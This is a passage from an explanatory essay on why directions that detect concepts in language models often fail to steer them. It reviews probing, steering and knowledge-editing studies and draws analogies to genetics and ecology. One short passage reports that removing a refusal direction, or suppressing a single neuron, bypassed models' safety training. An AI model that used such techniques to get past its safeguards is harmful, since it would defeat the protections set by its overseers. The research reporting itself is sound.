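where d is the gap between the average scores divided by the standard deviation within a group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Using x₁ alone, d is 1 and the AUROC is 0.76. With the weights (1, −0.9) the standard deviation falls to √0.19, or about 0.44, so d is 2.29 and the AUROC is 0.95.

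Steering by adding Δμ raises x₁ by 1 and leaves x₂ unchanged. Adding (1, −0.9) also lowers x₂ by 0.9, which disturbs whatever later layers use x₂ for. The probe's score is also a poor measure of whether steering worked. Adding only 0.55 of the vector (1, −0.9) raises the score by about 1, the usual gap between the groups, but raises x₁ by only 0.55.

Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier, when they trained classifiers on brain recordings to find which brain areas carried the signal. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a classifier often puts weight on sources with no relevant signal because this cancels noise they share with other sources. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed that multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data converts them into the pattern that the signal makes in the data. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked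 fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* calls the classifier a backward model and the converted version a forward model. For the best linear probe, the conversion recovers Δμ.

This doesn't prove that Δμ is the better direction for steering. If a later layer computed x₁ − 0.9x₂, a push along the probe's direction would change the result 1.35 times as much as an equally long push along Δμ. A network that had learned to cancel noise might well compute this. In 2024, Kiho Park and colleagues related the two kinds of direction through a "causal inner product", which redefines the angles between vectors. In the example, an inner product of the form uᵀΣ⁻¹v would relate them, because the probe's score for h is then the inner product of h with Δμ. But a network adds vectors in the ordinary way, so anyone steering it still has to choose between the two directions, and the better choice depends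 on how the later layers use the activations.

### Directions between the probe and the mean difference

Earlier comparisons, including the steering benchmark AxBench, tested a probe against the difference of means and nothing in between. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured a whole family of directions:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that the researcher chooses. With λ at zero this is the best probe, and as λ grows the direction turns towards Δμ. In the two-coordinate example it turns like this:

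| λ | Direction | Angle from Δμ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.9) | 42° | 0.95 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 24° | 0.87 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 0.78 |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.76 |

Real activations have thousands of coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer example texts than coordinates, so they could not invert Σ without adding λ.

The experiments covered two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three open models with 8 to 12 billion weights from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. The truthfulness data were true and false answers to a set of trick questions, and the sentiment data were positive and negative Yelp reviews. The measure of steering was how much it raised the probability of the true answer relative to the best false one, or of positive words relative to negative ones.

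Pushing harder in any direction changes the output more, so comparing directions at the same strength could favor one that merely disrupts the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that produced equal side effects. They measured how much each push changed each model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and set the strength so that this change reached a fixed small value.

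Detection worked best when λ was close to the average variance within a class, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance, which made the probe direction much closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the answers 21 to 64% as much as Δμ did at the same level of side effects.

They then repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of depth, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best directions for steering lay closer to Δμ than the best directions for detection. In 55 of those 59, the ranges of near-best directions for steering and for detection didn't overlap, although the criterion allowed them to.

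Sadeghi and Becker compared these results with the prediction that only the part of a push along Δμ affects behaviour. The cosine between the probe direction and Δμ was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push along the probe direction to be at most 1.5 times as strong as one along Δμ. The prediction correctly located the peak of the steering curve in all six cases, but it underestimated some effects. This suggests that later layers in these models read truthfulness and sentiment roughly along Δμ, without the noise cancellation that makes the probe so accurate.

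The sentiment results were less stable. At first the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56% better than Δμ on new data. But the probe used long reviews, while the steering used short prompts. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same short texts for both, the in-between direction lost its advantage in two of the three models. The best direction for detection still differed from the best direction for steering in all six cases.

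They measured steering by changes in probability, which may not change the model's answer, and measured side effects only on unrelated text. The separation was also weaker for a third concept, whether a model could answer a question correctly at all. In two of the three models, the probe direction made the model reply "I don't know" about as often as Δμ did.

Probes also usually transferred from one model to another better than Δμ did. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text and used them to transfer both kinds of direction. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the AUROC above chance that the receiving model's own probe had. A transferred Δμ kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe's in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some of this loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts worse than the neutral text.

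### Behaviours with one direction and behaviours with several

Some behaviours do have a single direction that works for both detection and control. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied how Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, formats its output. When asked for structured data in JSON, the model always wrapped the data in a code block, and the researchers wanted it to leave the code block out.

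They took the control direction from the model's last weight matrix. This matrix has a row for each token in the vocabulary, and moving the activations along a row makes that token more likely. They subtracted the row for the marker that opens a code block from the row for the opening brace that starts plain JSON. The resulting direction separated plain JSON from JSON in a code block, and adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the code block on every query while the answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions did the same.

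Refusal is the other well-known case. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts is a direction that also controls refusal, since removing it stops the model from refusing. Galeone and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kazemi and colleagues in which suppressing a single neuron bypassed the safety training of seven models. Activity in the same neuron detected harmful prompts about as well as a dedicated safety classifier.

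When Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, it made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones (AUROC 1.000). A single attention head also separated obscure real things from common ones almost perfectly, so the signal was probably more than a reaction to strange spellings.

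Adding the difference of means between invented and real questions made the model refuse less often. A sparse autoencoder feature was active on unfamiliar names, but amplifying it up to 50 times didn't produce more refusals.

To compare detection with control, they built a refusal direction from the output matrix, using words that tend to begin a refusal, and a detection direction from words that tend to begin a cautious answer. The cosine between the two was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. A detection direction computed from activations instead of the output matrix had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

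The figure of 0.12 may say more about the word lists than about the model. The detection direction adds "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This" and subtracts "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". The refusal direction adds "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" and subtracts "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". "I" and "The" have the same sign in both lists, and "It" has opposite signs. If the rows for different words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give

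cos = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

This calculation is only rough, because real rows aren't perpendicular. But it may help explain why the cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and barely changed after instruction tuning, since the word lists were the same each time. The value of −0.06 is better evidence that the directions differ, because one of the two directions compared doesn't depend on a word list.

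Galeone and colleagues rejected the idea that this angle, which can be calculated from the output weights alone, predicts which behaviours people can steer. For output format, a detector built from activations was also nearly perpendicular to the direction that controlled the format, so detection and control had lined up only because the researchers used the same vector for both. The two detectors of invented things were nearly perpendicular to each other too, although both worked almost perfectly. In thousands of dimensions, many directions can separate a hundred examples, so there is no single detection direction from which to measure an angle. Llama 3.2 1B had a similar cosine, 0.20, and refused every question about invented things without any steering.

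The researchers found that a better way to distinguish cases is by whether the control direction also works as a detector. The output-format direction was an almost perfect detector, while the refusal direction separated invented from real things with an AUROC of only about 0.7. But this test requires a control direction, so it doesn't replace trying out the steering.

The researchers also tried a compromise direction, turned 15 degrees from the detection direction towards the refusal direction. On new questions about obviously invented things, refusals rose from 40% to 73%. On questions about plausible-sounding inventions, such as a treaty that never existed, they rose from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. The researchers did not test the two original directions on these questions. In an earlier trial with 20 invented things, every angle from 0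 to 90 degrees had produced refusal rates of 80 to 90%, so turning the direction may have contributed little.

The record may be mixed because the studies computed their differences of means from different kinds of groups. Models mostly refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so the difference between those groups reflects what the model does. Gemma made up answers to most questions about invented things, so the difference between those questions and questions about real things mainly reflects the questions. Sadeghi and Becker formed their groups for the third concept from each model's own answers, and replies of "I don't know" made up 68 to 92% of one group. Adding the difference made the models abstain more often, by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where their wrong answers had varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points on questions where a model had kept giving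 the same wrong answer.

### Accurate probes and uncorrected errors

Correcting a mistake is harder than changing a format or getting a refusal. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on medical triage, which means picking out the patients who need urgent attention. Physicians judged that 144 of 400 patient messages and case notes contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, flagged 65 of the 144 (45%), but a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

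Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions. The comparison is loose, because AUROC measures how well a score ranks pairs of cases, while 45% is the share of hazards caught at one fixed threshold. Their scoring also undercounted the hazards the model flagged, because the program searched each reply for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed third-person advice, such as contacting the patient's provider. A refined version found that the model had flagged 73% of the hazards. If the refined version only added detections, the model had flagged about 40 of the 79 hazards originally counted as missed.

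The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. A physician wrote half of the cases, and 132 of those 200 were hazards. The other half were real messages from patients, and only 12 of them were hazards. Labelling every physician-written case hazardous and every real message harmless would give an AUROC of about 0.83 without any medical knowledge. The probe did much better, but part of its success may come from telling the two sources apart. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer.

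Basu and colleagues tried four ways of using a model's internals to correct the missed hazards. One used Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through a layer of 33,732 labelled concepts that a user can set by hand. The other three used Qwen.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
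| Raising hazard features in a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Adding a random direction at layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Each direction in the fourth and fifth rows is the difference in means between hazards the model caught and hazards it missed. At a strength of 1, neither produced a net improvement, and the direction at layer 23 performed about as well as a random one.

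The zeros for the sparse autoencoder are weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs from scratch to learn 16,384 features from only 62,662 tokens, fewer than four per feature. About 1,455 features (9%) were active on each token, although the method is meant to describe each token with only a few. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change, which is possible, but features that don't correspond to clean concepts could give the same result. They acknowledge that a better autoencoder might isolate hazards more effectively.

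The best result, 19 of 79 misses corrected, also calls for caution. The researchers derived the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and they describe no separate test set. They ran out of computing time to test a random direction at strength 10. They also don't report how many harmless cases the steered model flagged, and a model that flagged everything would correct every miss. Most of these weaknesses would make steering look better than it is, so the finding that it corrected only a minority of the errors probably still holds. The claim that the model contains near-perfect knowledge of the hazards is less well supported.

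Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, ran a larger test on medical exam questions with Llama 3.1 8B. Liu selected questions that the model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts, and studied the attempts in which it reasoned at length and got them wrong. These failures, which Liu calls overthinking, look like good candidates for correction because the model can already produce the right answer.

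A probe could tell overthinking from other wrong answers, but only weakly. Its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Averaged over the two kinds, its accuracy was 62.3%, and it caught only 34% of the overthinking cases.

Liu then tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 test questions, varying the layers, the strength and the way of computing the vector. None reliably improved accuracy, and neither did any of nine versions on Qwen 2.5 7B. The steering code worked, since it could change refusals.

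Steering changed 38 to 56% of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined closely, but the harmful changes mostly outnumbered the helpful ones, and the answers shifted towards a single letter. Adding the general direction from incorrect to correct reasoning lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

The drift towards one letter suggests a limit of fixed steering. A fixed vector adds the same thing to every prompt, which suits behaviour that should be the same every time, such as refusing or answering without a code block. But the right answer changes from one exam question to the next, so there may be no common direction towards it, even when a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones after the model has written them.

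The timing of the steering may matter too. Liu's probe read the activations at the last token of the finished answer. A probe on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, was right only 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Much of what Liu's probe detected therefore arose while the model was reasoning, so there would have been little of it to steer at the beginning.

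Liu proposes checking whether a direction is specific to the behaviour before trying to steer with it. About 88% of the overthinking direction was shared with the directions for other kinds of wrong answer, whereas the refusal direction shared almost nothing with them. The check makes sense if directions overlap, as the superposition hypothesis holds, but a comparison of two behaviours is weak evidence that it works in general.

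A probe can still be useful when steering fails. Liu used a different probe, trained to predict whether an answer was correct, to decide which answers to withhold. Its AUROC on the test questions was a modest 0.61, but withholding 40% of the answers raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points. Sadeghi and Becker used a probe to decide when to steer, pushing the model towards "I don't know" only on the questions the probe flagged. In Qwen, this kept 84% of the added abstentions on uncertain errors but only 29% of the unwanted ones on questions the model had answered correctly. In LLaMA, though, the spread of the model's probabilities for its first word was a better guide than the probe.

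### Unused information or crude steering

A good probe's direction can be useless for steering for two broad reasons. The network may not use the information the probe detects, like the toy network's extra copy of the Texas number, which no later layer used. Or the network may use it, but adding one fixed vector to every input may be too crude a way to change it.

Galeone and colleagues have some evidence that the network doesn't use the information in the detection direction. When they removed this direction from Gemma's late activations, its prediction for the next token hardly changed. The direction also made refusal words less likely and confident openings such as "The" more likely. But they removed only one direction, and their results show that many directions carry the same information.

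Liu's results suggest the opposite. Projecting the overthinking direction out of the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing ten random directions separately raised it by 0.3 points on average. Later layers must therefore use something along the overthinking direction. Liu notes that this could be the information about failure itself or other parts of the reasoning that share the direction.

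The difference between two groups' averages can also hide how much their members vary. When Liu moved each overthinking case by the difference between the average overthinking case and the average correct one, only 58% ended up closer to the correct average. Liu then trained a small neural network to adjust the activations differently for each input. This raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct answers wrong. The gain is consistent with fixed steering being too crude, but it doesn't prove that the model was using the information, since Wang and Veitch showed that an optimised edit can work even at randomly chosen places.

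Two experiments on the same cases would separate the explanations better, and both would suit the triage task. The first is to erase the information in cases where the model catches the hazard. The researcher would remove a direction, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than chance, because removing a single direction isn't enough. If the model still catches these hazards, it probably wasn't using the information at that layer. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much damage comes from removing directions in general.

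The other is an interchange intervention on pairs of messages that differ in one detail, such as whether a patient took 2 tablets or 20. The researcher copies activations from one run into the other, but only the part that the probes can read. Unlike a fixed steering vector, this gives each message values that the network computed for a nearly identical message.

| Erasing the information from hazards the model catches | Copying it between paired messages | Likely explanation |
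|---|---|---|
| The model misses them | The answer follows the copied information | The network uses the information, and a less crude intervention could work |
| Nothing changes | Nothing changes | The network doesn't use the information at that layer |
| The model misses them | Nothing changes | The erased directions also carried something else that the model needed |
| Nothing changes | The answer follows the copied information | The copy works through a dormant pathway, or another part of the network made up for the erasure |

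Liu erased a single direction but did not run an interchange, and lists distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to swap, among the methods still to try. The top two rows have very different practical consequences. If the network uses the information, someone can look for a better way to change it. If it doesn't, the model needs a new connection from the information to its answer, much as the toy network needed new connections to answer "Houston", and retraining is the usual way to create one.

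## Many small causes with many effects: the genome and the network

A change can act on the right cause and have the intended effect, yet do too much damage elsewhere to be worth making. This problem is familiar in genetics. Laboratories can read a person's whole genome cheaply, and gene-editing tools can rewrite chosen stretches of DNA, so geneticists can get at the causes they study much more easily than meteorologists can. Yet they can treat only a few inherited diseases this way, and they can't safely adjust most traits. Their success depends largely on how many causes a trait has and how many effects each cause has.

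### One mutation and twelve thousand variants

Sickle cell disease comes from a change to one letter of DNA in the gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. People who inherit the change from both parents make haemoglobin that clumps together after releasing its oxygen. The clumps bend red blood cells into sickle shapes, and the bent cells block small blood vessels and cause severe pain.

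Researchers had identified the faulty protein by the 1950s, but Casgevy, the first gene-editing treatment for the disease, won approval in Britain and the United States only in late 2023. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells, a laboratory edits them, and the patient gets them back after chemotherapy clears out the old ones. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients with long enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

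Casgevy leaves the faulty letter in place and gets the patient to make the form of haemoglobin that people make before birth. A gene called BCL11A helps to switch off this fetal form after birth, and Casgevy weakens that gene. As with facts in language models, the best place to intervene was not where the fault lay. BCL11A also does other jobs in other blood cells and in the developing brain, so disabling it everywhere would be dangerous. Because researchers understood the mechanism in detail, the treatment could instead cut a stretch of DNA that boosts BCL11A only in developing red blood cells.

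Height, by contrast, is polygenic, meaning that it has many small genetic causes. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, analysed the DNA of 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent variants associated with height. Together these variants account for 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry and about 10 to 20% among people of other ancestries.

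A rough calculation shows how little each variant does. Suppose that all 12,111 have the same effect, that each comes in two equally common versions, and that each copy of the "tall" version adds a centimetres. A person carries two copies of each stretch of DNA, so one variant contributes a²/2 to the variance. The standard deviation of height within one sex is about 6.5 centimetres, which gives

12,111 × a²/2 = 0.4 × 6.5²

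a ≈ 0.05 cm

Changing both copies of one variant would therefore add about a millimetre, and adding 5 centimetres would require changing nearly 50 variants early enough in life to affect growth. Real effects are unequal, so someone who picked the variants with the largest effects would need to change fewer.

Many of the 12,111 variants may also be markers, not causes. A variant can predict height because people tend to inherit it together with a nearby variant that affects height. Populations differ in which variants are inherited together and in how common the variants are, and Yengo and colleagues think these differences help explain why the predictions carry over poorly. Editing a marker would not change height, just as steering along a direction that a network never uses would not change its output.

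Many genes also affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Variants that weaken the gene HMGCR lower cholesterol but slightly raise the risk of type 2 diabetes. Statins, which block the enzyme this gene encodes, have both effects too. Someone who changed 50 height variants would have to find out what else each one affected.

Even when geneticists have correctly identified a trait's causes, polygenicity limits how much one genetic change can alter the trait, and pleiotropy makes it hard to avoid altering other traits too. Control is still possible, and breeders have transformed polygenic traits such as milk yield by choosing which animals reproduce, which shifts many variants slightly at once. They did this for centuries without knowing any genes. But pleiotropy still caused side effects, and the fertility of dairy cows fell as their milk yield rose.

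### What genetic evidence is worth to a drug developer

Incomplete knowledge of a disease's causes can still improve the odds of developing a drug for it. Only about 10% of drug programmes that enter clinical trials end in approval. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared programmes whose target gene had a known genetic link to the disease with programmes that had none. Those with a link were 2.6 times as likely to go from first trials to approval. The ratio was 3.7 where the evidence came from inherited diseases with a single known gene, such as sickle cell disease, partly because researchers can be more certain that they have the right gene.

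If drug programmes without genetic support succeed a little under 10% of the time, those with it succeed about a quarter of the time, so most of them still fail. The comparison is also retrospective. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* warns that earlier estimates of this kind were not restricted to programmes that genetic data had motivated. However, King, Davis and Degner (2019) found in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* that the advantage held prospectively for inherited single-gene diseases.

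The size of a variant's effect made no detectable difference in Minikel and colleagues' data. This makes sense because a common variant usually alters a gene's activity only slightly, while a drug can affect the same target much more strongly. A variant's small effect therefore doesn't prove that a drug acting on the same gene would have little effect.

Genetic support seems to help more with choosing a target that affects the disease than with avoiding other effects. According to *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, about half of failed drugs fail because they don't work and about a quarter because they aren't safe. Minikel and colleagues found that genetic support helped least in the first phase of trials, which mainly checks safety, and most in the later phases, which test whether the drug works. A genetic association shows that changing a gene's activity changes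 the disease, but it doesn't show what else would change.

Their diabetes example measures how often a known cause yields a treatment. Studies had linked 862 genes to type 2 diabetes, 217 of them before 2020. Approved drugs targeted 4 of the 19 genes with strong single-gene evidence. Among genes with only statistical evidence from large populations, they targeted 1 of the first 217 and 2 of the 645 found later, less than half a percent in both cases. That share may rise, because many of these genes were discovered recently and no company has yet tried to target them.

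### Too many concepts for the space

Superposition gives a network something very like pleiotropy. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that if a layer has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several concepts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls neurons that respond to many unrelated concepts polysemantic, and treats superposition as one possible cause. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which demonstrated superposition in very small networks, reports that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic.

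Turning up or down a neuron that takes part in several concepts affects all of them. Steering along a concept's direction partly avoids this problem, but the directions overlap too. Gemma 2 2B has a width of 2,304 dimensions, so at most 2,304 directions can be perpendicular to one another. A network can represent far more concepts if their directions are almost perpendicular and overlap slightly.

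How much "almost" costs is easy to work out for random directions. Take one direction and any set of 2,304 perpendicular axes. The squared cosines between the direction and the axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/2,304, and a typical cosine is

1/√2,304 = 1/48 ≈ 0.02

Suppose a later layer detects an unrelated concept by measuring how far the activations extend along that concept's direction. A push of size 50 along the first direction then changes this measurement by about 50/48, or roughly 1. Whether that matters depends on how much the measurement normally varies. If it is usually 1 when the concept is present, the push could make the network behave as if that concept had appeared.

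The push would also shift a great many concepts at once. With a million random directions, about a third would shift by more than 1, and one or two by more than 5. Doubling the push doubles every shift, so producing a behaviour that needs a strong push also causes strong side effects.

Overlap causes little trouble in ordinary use because only a few concepts are active at a time. If 100 unrelated concepts are each active at strength 1, their overlaps partly cancel and add noise of about √100/48, or 0.2, to the reading of any other concept. The push of size 50 adds as much noise as 2,500 such concepts.

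Trained directions aren't random, which can reduce or increase interference. In toy models, the directions spread apart, which reduces it. But related concepts may well have similar directions, so a push towards one also pushes towards the others. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* argues that such correlations inside the model are the main source of side effects from editing facts.

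That 2024 paper adds that a model may connect facts differently than people do, so an edit may disturb facts that seem unrelated to it.

### Facts that should change and facts that should not

A selective edit to one fact should also change the facts that depend on it, and leave the rest alone. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the footballer Lionel Messi moving to Inter Miami. A model edited to reflect the move should also update the league he plays in and the country he lives in, but not his mother's name. The paper calls these additional changes ripple effects.

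They tested ROME and two other editors on several models, counting only edits that had worked and only questions about facts the model had known beforehand. Average accuracy ranged from 38 to 66%. In at least 68% of the failures they examined, the edited model gave a new wrong answer or declined to answer, rather than returning to the old answer. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights.

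Edits worked less well for famous people and places, which have many more connected facts. After ROME edits, GPT-J correctly answered questions about an edit's logical consequences 53.8% of the time for randomly chosen subjects, but only 5.5% of the time for popular ones.

Newer editors try to protect other knowledge explicitly. AlphaEdit, a widely used method from Junfeng Fang and colleagues, collects the keys of many facts that should stay the same and allows only weight changes that have no effect on those keys. This doesn't protect keys outside that collection, as a small example shows. Suppose the edited fact has the key (1, 1) and the edit needs to change the output there by r. The simple version of ROME's update changes the output for any key k = (k₁, k₂) by r × (k₁ + k₂)/2. If AlphaEdit has to protect the key (1, 0), it can use only the second coordinate, so it changes the output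 by r × k₂.

| Key | Change from the simple edit | Change from AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited fact | r | r |
| (1, 0), a protected fact | r/2 | 0 |
| (0, 1), a fact outside the protected list | r/2 | r |

The edit now leaves the protected fact unchanged, but it harms the unlisted fact more than before. In a real model the protected list is only a sample, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that this makes the protection approximate and that the leakage accumulates over successive edits.

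*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for five editors on GPT-J. On average, the editors updated 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed and disturbed 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit disturbed 71.2%, the most of the five, though its protected list was not meant to cover the close neighbours of each edit.

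Their own method lists both kinds of neighbour for each edit and plans the changes together. On LLaMA3 with 8 billion weights, it scored 72.4 for keeping other facts about the same subject, compared with 58.7 for the best rival, and 72.1 for logical consequences, compared with 63.1. The edits themselves took hold slightly less often, scoring 96.2 against 99.2. Much of what the method needs is knowledge of the world, such as that changing a player's team changes his league, and a complete wiring diagram of the network wouldn't show which facts ought to follow from an edit.

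### Thousands of edits

Side effects too small to notice after one edit can add up. In d dimensions, a random unrelated key has a cosine of about 1/√d with each edited key, so the simple ROME update gives it about 1/√d of each change. If these disturbances are independent, n edits change its output by about √(n/d) times the size of one edit. With 2,304 dimensions, the total would match a full edit after about 2,304 edits. Real keys are not random, and better editing methods limit the overlap, so this is only a rough estimate.

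Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced AlphaEdit's published success rates in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, then continued well past the original 3,000 edits. The table gives their results for two models, in percent. An edit counts as successful if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so chance is about 50%.

| Edits | LLaMA3 8B: edits successful | LLaMA3 8B: neighbouring facts intact | GPT-J: edits successful | GPT-J: neighbouring facts intact |
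|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 89.5 | 15.7 | 83.4 |
| 2,000 | 99.3 | 69.0 | 99.8 | 75.7 |
| 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| 10,000 | 69.4 | 52.9 | 97.8 | 62.2 |

Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the strange recovery at 10,000 edits is real or an artefact of the evaluation. The edits also damaged abilities unrelated to the edited facts. LLaMA3's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 after 10,000 edits, and its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000. AlphaEdit largely failed on Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3, perhaps because their layers differ from those the method assumes.

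*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* offers an explanation of the damage.

 In it, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern turns one input direction v into one output direction u with strength σ. In LLaMA3, keeping only the strongest patterns, which made up 5% of the total strength, preserved about 63% of the model's performance on general language tasks. Random changes to these strong patterns did much more harm than changes of the same size to weak ones. Over 2,000 edits with MEMIT, the strong directions gradually rotated until they were almost perpendicular to the originals, and the model's abilities collapsed at about the same time.

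They therefore removed from each edit any component that touched the strong patterns. After 10,000 edits, models with this protection kept about 86% of their original performance on the general tasks. Without it, performance fell to nearly zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit, a more abrupt collapse than Suresh and Hariharan saw. This is good evidence for the weak form of the claim that understanding helps, because they used an account of how the damage happens to decide which part of each edit to leave out.

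Collapse may not be inevitable. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that a model stayed close to its unedited level on most general tasks after 10,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that its method, StableEdit, stayed robust on sequences of 500,000 and 2 million edits. These are the developers' own tests, and recalling an edited fact is easier than using it. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), a model with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits recalled recent ones fairly well but scored only about 0.4 on using edited facts in new contexts, whether the edits were old or recent.

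An editing method can also look stable because it changes very little. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that every method it tested got worse as edits accumulated, with sharp drops by 50 edits. Two methods looked steadier after more edits, but only because they left other facts alone while more of their edits failed.

### Whether sparse autoencoders help

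Sparse autoencoders should make changes more selective because they split activations into features that each stand for one concept. A developer could then adjust a single feature instead of a neuron that responds to many concepts. The developer can also use the autoencoder to check which other features changed.

So far there is little sign that sparse autoencoders have made the changes themselves more selective. On the AxBench steering benchmark, they did worse than prompting and fine-tuning under scoring that penalised answers that were incoherent or ignored the user's instructions. The failures on invented names and medical triage also suggest little improvement, although the triage autoencoder was poor.

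A sparse autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. Adding one feature's direction to the activations therefore changes the readings of other features too, however accurate its label is. A better label helps a person avoid changing the wrong concept, but it doesn't reduce the overlap.

### What a developer can do that a geneticist cannot

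Evolution produced the genome's tangled causes, and nobody can rerun it to separate them, but a developer can retrain a network with a different design or objective. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes an early attempt that replaced the usual function in each neuron with a "softmax linear unit" to discourage neurons from representing several concepts at once. As a result, more of the neurons represented only one concept each, but the rest became harder to interpret.

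In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which almost every weight was zero. Each simple task used a much smaller part of the network, but such models take far more computation to train and run than ordinary ones of the same ability. Some extra computation is to be expected if superposition lets a network store more than it otherwise could.

Developers can also separate only the knowledge they expect to remove, as in LACUNA, where some of it still leaked after removal. They must decide before training what somebody may later want to delete.

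The other advantage is that edits are easy to test. A drug company tests for side effects on a few thousand people over several years. A developer can run the edited model and the original on the same 100,000 prompts, compare every answer, and restore the old weights if the results are bad. Suresh and Hariharan reran all their ability tests after every 1,000 edits.

If a test of n independent cases finds no problem, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. A trial of 3,000 patients can rule out side effects more common than about 1 in 1,000, and a test of 100,000 prompts can rule out problems more common than about 1 in 33,000. A model that passes that test and answers 10 million prompts a day could still go wrong up to about 300 times a day.

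This holds only for prompts like those in the test and faults that the test can detect. AlphaEdit scored about 99% on the standard success measure while many neighbouring facts were wrong. Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models with excellent probability scores often wrote incoherent text, though they couldn't tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

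## Systems that compensate for a change: ecosystems and networks

A change can work as intended at first and still fail later because the rest of the system responds. Ecologists often meet this problem. Removing a predator or feeding a rare bird directly changes the numbers of one species. Its competitors, prey and predators then change too, and those changes affect the first species and one another. *Community Interaction Webs and Zooplankton Responses to Planktivory Manipulations* (Ives, Carpenter and Dennis, 1999) describes a species' response to a disturbance as depending on both the direct effect on its own growth and the indirect effects through other species.

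### Three competitors

Ecologists call a change that someone keeps up indefinitely, such as feeding a bird every winter, a press. Its long-run result can be the opposite of what the direct relations suggest. Suppose three species compete, and their numbers N₁, N₂ and N₃ settle where

N₁ + 0.6N₂ + cN₃ = r₁

0.6N₁ + N₂ + 0.6N₃ = r₂

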